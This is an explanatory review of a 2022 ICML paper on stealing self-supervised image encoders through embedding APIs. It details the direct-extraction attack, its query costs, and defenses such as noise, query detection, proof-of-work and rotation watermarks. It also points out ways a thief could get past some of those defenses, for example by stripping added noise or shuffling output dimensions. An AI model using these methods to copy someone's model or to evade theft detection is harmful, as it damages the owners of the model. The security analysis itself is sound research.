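# Stealing self-supervised encoders: the ICML 2022 paper by Adam Dziedzic and colleagues

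## What an encoder API sells and what it means to steal one

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers that other models can use. This list is called the input's representation, or embedding. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere train encoders at considerable expense, keep them on their own servers, and sell access through an API. A customer's program sends an input and gets back its representation. Model extraction, or model stealing, means training a copy of a model on the outputs it returns to queries.

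Adam Dziedzic, Nikita Dhawan, Muhammad Ahmad Kaleem, Jonas Guan and Nicolas Papernot, all then at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, studied the theft of encoders in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, presented at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They claim that an attacker can sometimes copy an encoder with fewer than a fifth as many queries as the encoder had training examples. They also claim that defenses built for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, either fail on encoders or are hard to adapt to them.

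### How an encoder learns without labels

Training a classifier usually requires labeled data, such as photographs that someone has marked "cat" or "truck". Self-supervised learning (SSL) needs no labels because it gets its training signal from the data itself. The most important SSL method for the ICML paper is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

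SimCLR starts from a batch of unlabeled images and makes two augmentations, or altered versions, of each one by cropping it at random, distorting its colors and blurring it. The encoder turns every version into a representation *h*. A small extra network, the projection head, then maps *h* to a shorter vector *z*, and the training objective applies to the *z* vectors. For two versions *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

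$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles) and τ is a constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The sum runs over every other version in the batch. With two images there are four versions, so each has one partner and two strangers. If the similarity is 0.8 to the partner and 0.2 to each stranger, and τ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.47. Raise the partner's similarity to 1 and lower the strangers' to 0, and it falls to about 0.24. Training therefore pulls the two versions of an image together and pushes different images apart, which is why such objectives go by the name of contrastive losses. Dziedzic and his co-authors call this one InfoNCE.

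The choice of augmentations matters a good deal. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colors, so without color distortion a network could match them by color alone and learn little about what they depict.

Chen and colleagues throw away the projection head once training ends and keep only the encoder. They found that *h* worked better than *z* for later tasks, by more than ten percentage points in linear evaluation (explained below). They conjectured that the head removes information about whatever the augmentations change, such as color or orientation, and that later tasks need some of this information. A side experiment in which they added rotations to the training supports this. A small network could identify which of four rotations an image had undergone 67.6% of the time from *h*, but only 25.6% of the time from the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. A company that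 sells representations would therefore ordinarily sell *h*, which is a vector of 2,048 numbers for the common ResNet-50 architecture.

### What the customer does with the numbers

OpenAI opened its embeddings service in January 2022, six months before the ICML conference. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) lists some early users. Fabius, which analyzes customer conversations, used embeddings to find requests for a feature in call transcripts even when callers described it in different words. A physics group at JetBrains Research used them to search bulletins of astronomical events. The service's encoders were trained in much the same way as SimCLR. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, used neighboring passages on the internet as matching pairs, and their models returned between 1,024 and 12,288 numbers per text.

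Dziedzic and Papernot explain in their blog post *On stealing and defending self-supervised models* that a company selling representations rather than finished answers need not know which labels a client cares about, so one encoder can serve both a hospital and a law firm. (The post's printed date of July 2020 must be wrong, since it describes work from 2022.) The client obtains representations for a modest number of labeled examples and trains a small classifier on them. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022) describes the same arrangement, in which each new task requires training and storing only the classification head. For ten classes and 2,048-number representations, a linear classifier has 20,490 adjustable values, compared with about 24 million in a ResNet-50. The client still has to query the API and pay for every new input.

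Researchers evaluate encoders in much the same way. In linear evaluation, they freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on its representations of a labeled data set, and report accuracy on held-out test data. The layer can only weight and add the numbers it receives, so a high score means that the representations already separate the classes well. The largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels. The method is still in use. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) applies a single linear projection to the 1,536-number output of a frozen image encoder.

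Nearly every accuracy figure in the ICML paper comes from linear evaluation. Dziedzic and colleagues trained the linear layer on the full labeled training set of each downstream task, meaning each specific job the representations might be used for. The scores therefore don't measure how well a stolen encoder would work for a user with only a handful of labels, which is the situation that makes encoders attractive to buy. Linear evaluation also measures an encoder's usefulness for a task rather than its resemblance to the victim, so a copy can outscore its original. One encoder stolen from a victim trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 69.6% on pictures of house-number digits, where the victim scored 65.1%.

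### Model extraction before 2022

Model stealing is older than the encoder business. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing and its prevention, traces the attack back to 2005, though most of the literature dates from 2016 onward. That year, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described an adversary who can query a model but doesn't know its parameters or training data, and who tries to duplicate what it does.

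Their simplest case is logistic regression, a basic two-class model that multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who receives the exact probability can reverse that conversion to get one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitably varied queries are enough to recover every parameter. Across their data sets this took 41 queries on average, and at Google's prices at the time an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The team also extracted models from the live services of Amazon and BigML, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts.

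Equation-solving of this kind rarely works on large neural networks, so attackers usually send the victim many inputs and train a new network on the answers. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API for as little as $30, and found that the copy could have a different architecture from the original. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, extracted language models for a few hundred dollars with queries that could be random strings of words. Whether these attacks endangered real products remained in dispute, and *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) questioned in its subtitle whether the threat was real or a "boogeyman". *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats training on a victim's returned probabilities as the standard black-box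 attack.

In nearly all this work, the victim model gave answers to a particular task. Oliynyk and colleagues observed in 2022 that research had mainly focused on supervised learning, where models learn from labels, and reinforcement learning, where they learn from rewards. Encoders trained without labels were largely missing from it.

### What counts as a copy

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, which Jagielski, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues distinguished in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). For task accuracy, the stolen model must give the right answers, whether or not the victim does. For fidelity, it must agree with the victim on some range of inputs, mistakes included. Functional equivalence, the most demanding goal, is agreement on every possible input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) adds a tolerance, counting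 two models as equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its attack recovers a network layer by layer.

Training on the victim's answers is a poor way to make a copy that agrees closely with the victim. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly extracted a small classifier of clothing images, and even when they fixed every source of randomness they could control, the copies agreed with the victim on only 93.7% of test images.

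The right goal depends on the motive. A thief who wants a working product for free needs task accuracy, while one using the copy for reconnaissance, such as learning how to get spam past a filter or what was in the training data, benefits from fidelity. Money is the more obvious motive with encoders. Dziedzic and colleagues cite an estimate that training a large BERT, a widely used text encoder, can cost more than $1 million. The blog post adds another group's figures for a self-supervised ResNet-50, about $5,714 to train and $72 to steal. Avoiding the API's fees is a weaker reason to steal than it was, at least for text, though lower fees also make the thief's queries cheaper. OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022) announced a price 99.8% below that of its previous most capable embedding model. By the time of *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), OpenAI's cheapest embedding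 model cost two cents per million tokens, or word fragments.

The ICML attacks aim to produce a useful encoder, which can be useful even if its representations are far from the victim's. The team compared a victim trained on CIFAR-10 with an independent encoder that had the same architecture and training data but a different random seed. Their representations of the victim's training images were an average distance of 34.1 apart. A copy stolen with 9,000 queries and the InfoNCE loss was farther from the victim, at 44, while one stolen with SoftNN, another contrastive loss, was at 14.4. Yet in the paper's 9,000-query attacks on a CIFAR-10 victim, both losses produced copies within four points of the victim's CIFAR-10 accuracy. This is probably because InfoNCE, in its usual form, compares only the directions of vectors, whereas the distance also depends on their lengths. Whatever the reason,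 a useful stolen encoder can be farther from its victim than an independently trained one, which makes it harder to prove theft by comparing outputs.

### What the attacker knows

In the ICML paper's threat model, which defines what an attacker can see and do, the attacker may submit any input but sees only the representation that comes back. The victim's parameters and internal layers stay hidden. The projection head is normally hidden too, although the team also tried one attack with access to it. The paper considers both attackers who know the victim's architecture, augmentations, loss function and training data and attackers who don't.

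The experiments tend to assume a well-informed attacker. The pseudocode for the main attack starts the copy with an architecture similar to the victim's, and the training settings are also similar. The attacker's images vary more, with some attacks using images from the victim's own training set and others using a different data set.

Customers and thieves both send inputs to the API and collect representations. A customer uses them to train a small classifier and keeps using the API, while a thief uses them to train an entire encoder and then no longer needs the service.

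The services that motivated the paper, OpenAI's and Cohere's, offered text embeddings, but every victim in its experiments is an image encoder. The team left large text encoders to future work. Commercial embedding services have since expanded beyond text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced a Google model in March 2026 that accepts images, video and audio as well as text, and Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* lists outputs of 128 to 3,072 numbers.

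### Do richer outputs leak more?

The paper's central idea is that encoders are easier to steal than classifiers because each answer reveals more information. Earlier work on classifiers had already linked more detailed outputs to easier theft. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks needed up to 100 times more queries when they used only class labels, without probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues ranked outputs from a single label, through confidence scores, to a network's raw scores for every class, and expected attackers to do better at each step. A representation reveals much more than even the raw scores.

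A label naming one of ten equally likely classes conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An encoder's output vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at the usual 32 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits, nearly 20,000 times as much.

That ratio doesn't measure leakage, because the size of a vector is only an upper limit on what it reveals. Its entries may largely repeat one another, and their last digits may be close to noise. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its new large embedding model, with its output cut to 256 numbers, still beat an older model's full 1,536 on a standard benchmark. These were different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much either vector leaks, but it does show that length is a bad guide to content. A thief also cares how much each answer helps train the copy, and the attacker's own data can make up for outputs that reveal little. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier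 with only 250 queries, reaching 88% accuracy against the victim's 95.75%. They could do this because their attacker already had the rest of the training images, without labels, and could learn from those too.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly. They stole a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 through its representations, then added a CIFAR-10 classification layer to the encoder and stole the resulting classifier through its labels. Under linear evaluation, the copy made from representations scored 75.5% on CIFAR-10 and the copy made from labels scored 66.9%. The gap was much wider on house-number digits, where they scored 69.6% and 38.1%.

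The result is consistent with the hypothesis, but the wider gap is weaker evidence for it than the 8.6-point gap on CIFAR-10. Labels such as "frog" and "truck" carry little information about the shapes of digits, so a copy trained on them would probably do badly on digits however many bits each label contained. Even on CIFAR-10, the two attacks differ in what the copy learns to imitate as well as in how much information each answer contains. Separating these effects would require stealing the same encoder repeatedly while varying how many of its 2,048 numbers the API returns.

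## How the attack works and how cheap it was

Dziedzic and colleagues call their main attack direct extraction. Like SimCLR, it compares outputs for two altered versions of an image, but the victim encoder processes one version and the attacker's new encoder, the only one being trained, processes the other.

1. The attacker sets up a new encoder, the future copy, and gathers images to use as queries.
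2. From each image the attacker makes two views, *w* and *w′*. In the example that Dziedzic and Papernot give on their blog, the image is a photograph of a corgi, flipped for one view and turned gray for the other. The attacker may also skip the alterations and use the plain image twice.
3. The attacker sends *w′* to the API and receives the victim's representation, *y*ᵥ.
4. The attacker runs *w* through the copy, which produces its own representation, *y*ₐ.
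5. A loss function turns the mismatch between *y*ᵥ and *y*ₐ into a single number, 𝓛.
6. The attacker nudges the copy's weights θₐ in the direction that lowers this number, θₐ ← θₐ − η∇𝓛, where η sets the size of the step. Steps 2 to 6 then repeat with more images.

The victim's answer is a fixed target, so working out how to adjust the weights involves the copy alone.

### Comparing two representations

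The simplest loss is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the two encoders' outputs. For a batch of *N* images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left\lVert y_v^{(k)} - y_a^{(k)} \right\rVert_2^2$$

MSE treats every image separately. InfoNCE also uses the other images in the batch. The copy's output for image *k* should resemble the victim's output for image *k* more than it resembles the victim's outputs for anything else:

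$$\ell_k = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(y_a^{(k)}, y_v^{(k)})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(y_a^{(k)}, y_v^{(j)})/\tau)}$$

This is the SimCLR loss with one set of outputs replaced by the victim's. In a batch of three images with a temperature τ of 0.5, the copy's output for the first image might have a similarity of 0.9 to the victim's output for that image, and of 0.1 and 0 to the victim's outputs for the other two. Dividing by 0.5 and exponentiating gives 6.05, 1.22 and 1. The matching term makes up 73% of the total, and the loss is about 0.31. If the similarity to the matching output were only 0.3, the matching term's share would fall to 45% and the loss would rise to about 0.80.

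The two losses can give very different results for the same pair of outputs. If the victim returns (3, 4) and the copy returns (6, 8), the squared distance is 25, but the vectors point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. InfoNCE also makes more use of each victim output the attacker pays for. In a batch of 100 images, each output serves once as the match and 99 times as a non-match.

The team also tried soft nearest neighbors (SoftNN) and several other losses. Symmetrized losses use a small extra network to predict one view's output from the other's, then swap the two views and add the results. A supervised contrastive loss uses class labels, which an attacker could take from a public data set such as ImageNet.

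### Going through the projection head

SimCLR applies its loss after the projection head, so an attacker might get better results by comparing outputs there too. The attacker normally can't access that head, so the first variant of the attack builds a substitute. The attacker sends the victim encoder two views of each image, passes both returned representations through a new head, and trains that head until its two outputs match. The attacker then keeps this head in place while training the copy.

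This requires more of the attacker, who must make two queries for every image used to build the head and know something about the victim's augmentations and loss function. The second variant assumes that the attacker can use the victim's real head or that the company releases the head's outputs. Few companies would allow either on purpose, and the team presents this variant as the extreme case.

### Stealing from a CIFAR-10 encoder

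Dziedzic and colleagues trained a SimCLR victim encoder on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker 9,000 queries. They report that the victim scored 79.0% on CIFAR-10 under linear evaluation, while a copy made by direct extraction scored 76.9%. The copy scored 75.6% with the victim's real head and 59.9% with a recreated head.

The 1.3-point gap between direct extraction and head access is weak evidence about the value of the head, because the first attack used SoftNN and the second used InfoNCE. Head access did better on SVHN, the house-number digits, while direct extraction did better on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The recreated head's poor score is harder to attribute to chance. The real head gave a copy nearly 16 points better, so the problem is probably the substitute head rather than the use of a head. There is little reason to expect a network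 trained only to make two views agree to resemble the head the victim was trained with. But the result depended on the loss, and with InfoNCE the copy was more accurate when the attacker recreated the head first.

Direct attacks using the SoftNN and InfoNCE losses differed by less than two points on CIFAR-10. Dziedzic and Papernot still describe the loss as one of the most important choices an attacker makes, and they found that contrastive losses worked best for stealing. The team made direct extraction its standard method because it matched or beat the alternatives and required less knowledge of the victim.

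The 9,000 queries came from the CIFAR-10 test set, the 10,000 images on which researchers normally measure accuracy. The CIFAR-10 score therefore either covers images that the copy had already trained on, though without their labels, or rests on the remaining 1,000. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a guide to evaluating model stealing, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to leave a predefined test set intact, because using part of it for the attack makes results hard to compare. The scores on STL10 and SVHN don't have this problem.

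The team used the same kind of victim, which returns 512 numbers per image, to compare stealing from representations with stealing from labels. The labels covered the same ten classes as the CIFAR-10 test, which gave stealing from labels a large advantage on that test. Stealing from representations still scored 8.6 points higher, and this gap may understate its advantage for making a general-purpose copy. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) also found in their experiments that stealing from representations worked better.

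### Stealing from an ImageNet encoder

The team also attacked a larger target, a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images with SimSiam, a method related to SimCLR that needs no non-matching pairs. Anyone could download this model, so stealing it harmed nobody. The attacks used between 50,000 and 250,000 queries, and the team tested the copies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), STL10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

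In their introduction, Dziedzic and colleagues highlight Fashion-MNIST, on which the victim scored 91.9% and a copy made with InfoNCE and 200,000 queries scored 90.5%. The gap is 1.4 points, although they describe it as within 1% in their conclusion.

The attack worked much less well on the other tasks. On CIFAR-100, the copy made with 200,000 queries fell 18 points short of the victim. With 250,000 queries, the best copy reached 57.0%, 14 points below the victim's score of about 71%. In the paper's text, the loss is given as up to 17%, which doesn't match these results even as a relative loss, since 14 points out of 71 is about 20% and 18 points is about 25%. On SVHN, the copy made with 200,000 queries was 31 points behind.

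The choice of headline result matters more than these small discrepancies. A buyer pays for a general-purpose encoder because it works on many tasks, and at 200,000 queries the copy that nearly matched its victim on clothing was far behind on digits and on the 100-class photographs. It is fair to say that the attack recovered a useful encoder, but not one that matched the victim's quality on every task. Oliynyk and colleagues note a similar habit in the literature on classifiers, where 45 of the 47 papers they examined used CIFAR-10 or one of the MNIST sets and only eight used CIFAR-100. They also found that attacks generally succeed better on MNIST, the simplest of these sets, than on harder ones.

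### What "less than one fifth" measures

The paper's best-known figure is that an attacker can sometimes steal an encoder with less than one fifth of "the queries required to train the victim". Encoders aren't trained with queries, and Dziedzic and Papernot put it more clearly on their blog, where they compare the number of stealing queries with the number of data points in the victim's training set. For CIFAR-10, that is 9,000 queries against 50,000 data points, or 18%. For ImageNet, it is 200,000 against 1.2 million, or about 17%. The better CIFAR-100 result took 250,000 queries, which is about 21% of the ImageNet training set and so slightly more than one fifth.

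The fraction is a ratio of two counts of images, so it doesn't measure an attacker's costs, which also depend on the fee per query and on computation. Two hundred thousand queries cost $20 at a hundredth of a cent each and $2,000 at one cent each, but the ratio is the same. The attacker also has to train an entire encoder, and the cost of that depends on the size of the network and the number of training passes through the images.

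In the paper's pseudocode, the attacker queries the victim inside the training loop, with a freshly altered view each time, so 100 passes over 9,000 images would take 900,000 queries. The figure of 9,000 holds only if the attacker queries the victim once per image, then stores and reuses the output. The attack in *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is designed to save queries this way, using the victim's output for an original image as the target for its altered versions.

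Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, model the cost of a data set as *n*(*p* + *c*), where *n* is the number of examples, *p* the price of an answer or label for each, and *c* the cost of collecting each one. They wrote the model for classifiers, whose owners pay for labels. The owner of a self-supervised encoder needs no labels, so the owner's data cost is just *nc*. An attacker who uses a fifth as many images, collected at the same cost, pays *n*(*p* + *c*)/5, which is less than *nc* only if the fee per query is below 4*c*. When the images are free to scrape from the web, *c* is close to zero and the attacker saves nothing on data. Stealing the encoder can then save money only on computation, which the one-fifth figure doesn't include.

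The attacker also needs suitable images. The best attacks on the ImageNet encoder used images from ImageNet itself, which was the victim's training data. An outsider might manage this when a company has trained on a public collection, but not when its data are private. Shafran and colleagues, including Papernot, list the ICML paper among attacks that assume access to data like the victim's. In their experiments on classifiers, this access mattered more than how cleverly the attacker chose queries. They conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated because attacker and victim bear comparable costs.

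Oliynyk and colleagues found that most of the published attacks on image classifiers they examined used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example. The ICML attacks' ratio of one-fifth is well within that range, so it can't by itself show that encoders are easier to steal than classifiers. That claim has to rest on the comparison of representations with labels. *Stealing and Defending Transformer-based Encoders* (2022) reports a much larger reduction for sentence encoders, with 40 times fewer queries.

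Self-supervised learning can also often manage with a fraction of the data. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), Cole, Yang and colleagues trained SimCLR on subsets of several large image collections. Cutting the training set from a million images to 250,000 lowered accuracy by only two to four points, although going down to 50,000 often lowered it by more than ten further points. The victim's owner could perhaps have used far fewer images too, so a thief who needs only a fifth as many may be saving less data by querying the victim than that ratio suggests.

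### The missing control

An attacker with 200,000 images could train an encoder on them with SimCLR or SimSiam without paying for the API. To measure how much the victim's answers add, the team would need to train such an encoder on the same query images, with the same architecture and amount of computation, and run the same downstream tests. If it scored 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with the stolen copy's 77%, the victim's answers would have added 17 points. If it scored 75%, they would have added only two, and the attacker would have gained little by paying for the queries.

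The ICML paper reports no such control. The independent encoder in the team's distance comparison can't serve as one, because it was trained on the victim's training set and the paper gives no downstream accuracy for it. The results hint that the copies learned partly from the query images themselves. Several copies of the CIFAR-10 victim scored higher than it did on SVHN, which would be odd if they had learned only from its outputs.

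Results from other work can serve as only a rough substitute for the control. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained encoders with SimSiam and with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This was about a tenth of the data, and fewer images than the 250,000 queries used in the largest attack. They also trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on STL10. They trained all of these encoders without a victim.

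| Encoder | Source of training signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best stolen copy, Dziedzic and colleagues | Victim's answers on ImageNet images | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| SimSiam ResNet-50, Lee and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes, no victim | 86.89% | 66.33% |
| MoCo v2 ResNet-50, Lee and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes, no victim | 84.60% | 61.60% |
| SimSiam ResNet-18, Lee and colleagues | STL10, no victim | 82.35% | 54.90% |

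Both ResNet-50 encoders trained without a victim beat the best stolen copy on both tasks, and even the ResNet-18 beat it on CIFAR-10. Someone with some ImageNet pictures and no API account could therefore reach the stolen copy's scores of 80.0% and 57.0%, which makes it hard to attribute those scores to theft without a matched comparison. The victim's answers may still have helped. Lee and colleagues trained their ResNet-50s for 500 passes over the images, and differences in training or evaluation could account for much of the gap.

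Shafran and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on classifiers. They gave an attacker part of the victim's training set and labeled it with the victim's full probabilities, its top label alone, or the true labels. The resulting models performed almost equally well and learned about equally fast. An attacker using the victim's answers reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 92.09% with half of them, compared with the victim's 95.54%. The victim was acting as a source of labels, which the attacker might have been able to get elsewhere for less money.

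An encoder's answers may well be worth more than that, since no labeling service sells 2,048-number representations. In some settings, though, an attacker may not need them. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can obtain an encoder for graphs (data made of linked points) without querying the victim, either by training one locally or, in some cases, by leaving its weights random. The evidence on images is more favorable to the ICML team. In experiments on a different attack, Liu and colleagues found that their stolen encoder outperformed one trained locally. The victim's answers can therefore help, but no one has measured how much they helped in the ICML attacks.

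## Why defenses built for classifiers fail on encoders, and what was tried next

Dziedzic and colleagues examined five defenses designed for classifiers. These included active defenses, which hinder a theft while it happens, and reactive ones, which help the owner prove it afterwards. The team traced the defenses' difficulties with encoders to two main causes. Encoders have no labels, which several of the defenses depend on, and their outputs reveal much more than a short list of class probabilities does.

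### Altering the answers

Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz developed, alters a classifier's answers to mislead anyone who trains on them. According to *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), the owner returns a weighted average of the true probabilities *y* and a poisoning distribution η:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,\eta$$

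The owner chooses η to push the thief's training step as far as possible from its correct direction, and α sets the strength of the poison. Suppose the model's original output is 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. If η puts all its probability on truck and α is 0.3, the API returns 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37. Cat still ranks first, so a customer who only needs the top label gets the same answer.

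An encoder has no top label to preserve, and its customers feed all the numbers into classifiers of their own. The owner therefore needs an altered representation ỹᵥ that spoils the training of the thief's encoder *F* but not of the customer's classifier *G*. If the thief uses MSE, the true and altered answers give these training steps:

$$a = -\tfrac{2}{n}\nabla_\theta F^{T}\,(F(x)-y_v), \qquad b = -\tfrac{2}{n}\nabla_\theta F^{T}\,(F(x)-\tilde{y}_v)$$

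The owner wants *a* and *b* to differ as much as possible. The customer's two steps, which the owner wants to keep alike, are

$$c = \nabla_\phi \log G(y_v)^{T}\,t, \qquad d = \nabla_\phi \log G(\tilde{y}_v)^{T}\,t$$

where *t* is the customer's label for the image. The owner can see neither *F* nor *G*, and so must train a surrogate, or stand-in, for each. The owner must also guess *t*. One customer might use a chest X-ray to predict disease and another to predict age, and every task the owner tries to protect leaves less room for poison. A thief who uses InfoNCE instead of MSE also changes the first pair of equations. The team offered this analysis without building the defense, so it shows that poisoning would be expensive and would rest on guesswork, but not that it would fail.

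Dziedzic and colleagues tested adding plain random noise to the representations. A simulated customer trained a small network on the noisy representations, while a thief used 9,000 queries and the MSE loss to train a copy of the encoder. The table gives both parties' accuracy on CIFAR-10 for noise with a mean of 10 and a mean of zero, where σ is the noise's standard deviation.

| σ | Customer, mean 10 | Thief, mean 10 | Customer, mean 0 | Thief, mean 0 |
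|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 65.7% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 56.9% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 63.4% |

Dziedzic and colleagues say customers lose 1 to 2 points, which is right for σ = 1, but at σ = 4 they lose almost five. Comparing the two kinds of noise reveals a more serious weakness in the defense. With zero-mean noise, the thief stays within a point of the customer at every level. Noise with a mean of 10 is zero-mean noise plus the constant 10, so the constant must cause nearly all of the thief's extra loss. A thief can easily remove it by averaging each position in the vector over many answers and subtracting the result, without knowing what constant the owner added. The team tested only an attacker who doesn't adjust to the defense. One who does would probably recover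 most of the nine or so points.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) also suggests noise and shortened outputs for graph encoders, along with query limits and watermarks. It warns that too much noise may lower accuracy for customers.

### Spotting thieves or slowing them down

Another approach is to look for suspicious queries. These are harder to recognize for an encoder, whose customers may send almost anything, than for a road sign classifier, whose owner can expect pictures of road signs. PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, also performs poorly against attacks that use only natural images, which are all an encoder thief needs.

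Some attackers send queries in a recognizable pattern. Anyone who recreates the projection head sends two augmentations of each image, and the encoder is trained to give such pairs similar outputs. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed storing the projection-head outputs for each user's past queries and comparing new outputs with them. At a cosine-similarity threshold of 0.5, the check had a false-positive rate of 15.5% and missed 21.3% of the true pairs. A threshold of 0.55 cut the false-positive rate to 7.0% but missed 34.1% of the true pairs.

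The team then replaced the answers to matching queries with heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a thief who used two augmentations per image fell from 53.1% to 41.2%, while the customer's fell only from 66.9% to 65.4%. This is a better trade-off than adding noise to every answer, but the thief can avoid it by sending each image once. Direct extraction allows this, and the team says it prefers that method partly because it is less likely to be detected. A thief could also send the two versions from different accounts, which would force the owner to search for matches across all accounts.

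Calibrated proof-of-work, an earlier defense by Dziedzic, Kaleem, Lu and Papernot, makes a model's answers slower to obtain without changing them. Before reading an answer, the user's computer must find a suffix for a given string so that the hash of the combined string begins with a set number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. The owner sets harder puzzles for users whose queries extract more information than a normal customer's would.

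A classifier's probabilities can be used to estimate how much information a query leaks. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy, or uncertainty, of 0.16 bits, while three equal probabilities have 1.58 bits. A more elaborate method, PATE, uses the predictions of several models trained on the owner's data. Neither method works on a representation, because its entries aren't probabilities. The owner could compute the entropy of the input image instead, but that doesn't measure anything about the model. The owner also has no typical customer to calibrate against. The team ran no experiment on this defense. They concluded that requiring a small puzzle for every query could keep users from flooding the API, but that matching the puzzle's difficulty to the information leaked would be hard.

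### Watermarks

The owner of a classifier can train it to give a chosen label whenever an input contains a secret trigger. A copy trained on the classifier's answers may learn the same response, which is then evidence of theft. An encoder returns no labels, so as a watermark Dziedzic and colleagues used a hidden ability to tell how far an image has been rotated.

The watermark relied on rotation, which SimCLR's usual augmentations don't include. The team made two views of each training image, one rotated by 0 to 180 degrees and the other by 180 to 360. They trained a small network to predict from the representation which range the angle fell in, and trained the encoder on this task alongside its ordinary one. To test a suspect encoder, the owner runs rotated images through it and passes the representations to the same small network. If the encoder was trained independently, the network's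 accuracy should be about 50%, which is chance.

In most runs, stolen copies scored between roughly 55% and 64%. They scored 74% to 79% when the thief happened to rotate the query images and used MSE or SoftNN. The reported p-values ranged from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻²¹. Each is the probability of seeing so large a gap by luck if the suspect were no better than an independent encoder. The gaps were only 6 to 11 percentage points, but a large enough test will make even a small gap significant. The tests also appear to use only one independent encoder for comparison. If so, the p-values account for luck in the choice of images but not for differences among honestly trained encoders.

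For the method to work, the team assumes that encoders that were not stolen do not happen to carry the same rotation information, and that thieves cannot guess the task and remove it without more or less training from scratch.

A thief may not need to remove the watermark to evade detection. The owner's small network was trained on the victim's outputs, with the numbers in a fixed order, so a thief could shuffle the copy's outputs the same way every time. A customer's linear classifier would learn just as well from the shuffled outputs, but the owner's network would probably do no better than chance. Dziedzic and Papernot acknowledge on their blog that a thief can disguise the representations to fool the rotation test. The owner could retrain the small network on the suspect's outputs, but encoders that weren't stolen might then be flagged too, since Chen and colleagues had predicted rotations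 from the outputs of an encoder with no watermark.

Later in 2022, a larger team that included all five ICML authors raised broader objections to watermarks in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022). An owner must retrain a finished encoder to add or update a watermark, which is impractical for large models. Attackers have also repeatedly removed watermarks without much loss of performance, for example by fine-tuning the copy or pruning it (deleting some of its weights). These objections apply to the rotation task and to SSLGuard, another group's watermark for encoders. Even so, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) returned to watermarks for text encoders in *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, using secret downstream tasks.

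### Training data as a signature

Dataset inference requires no change to the model. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the method for classifiers. Classifiers tend to place their training examples farther from their decision boundaries, where the answer switches from one class to another, than examples they have never seen. A stolen copy inherits some of this tendency. The owner compares how far private training examples and public examples lie from the suspect model's boundaries, and a statistical test returns either "stolen" or "inconclusive", so it cannot show that a model was not stolen.

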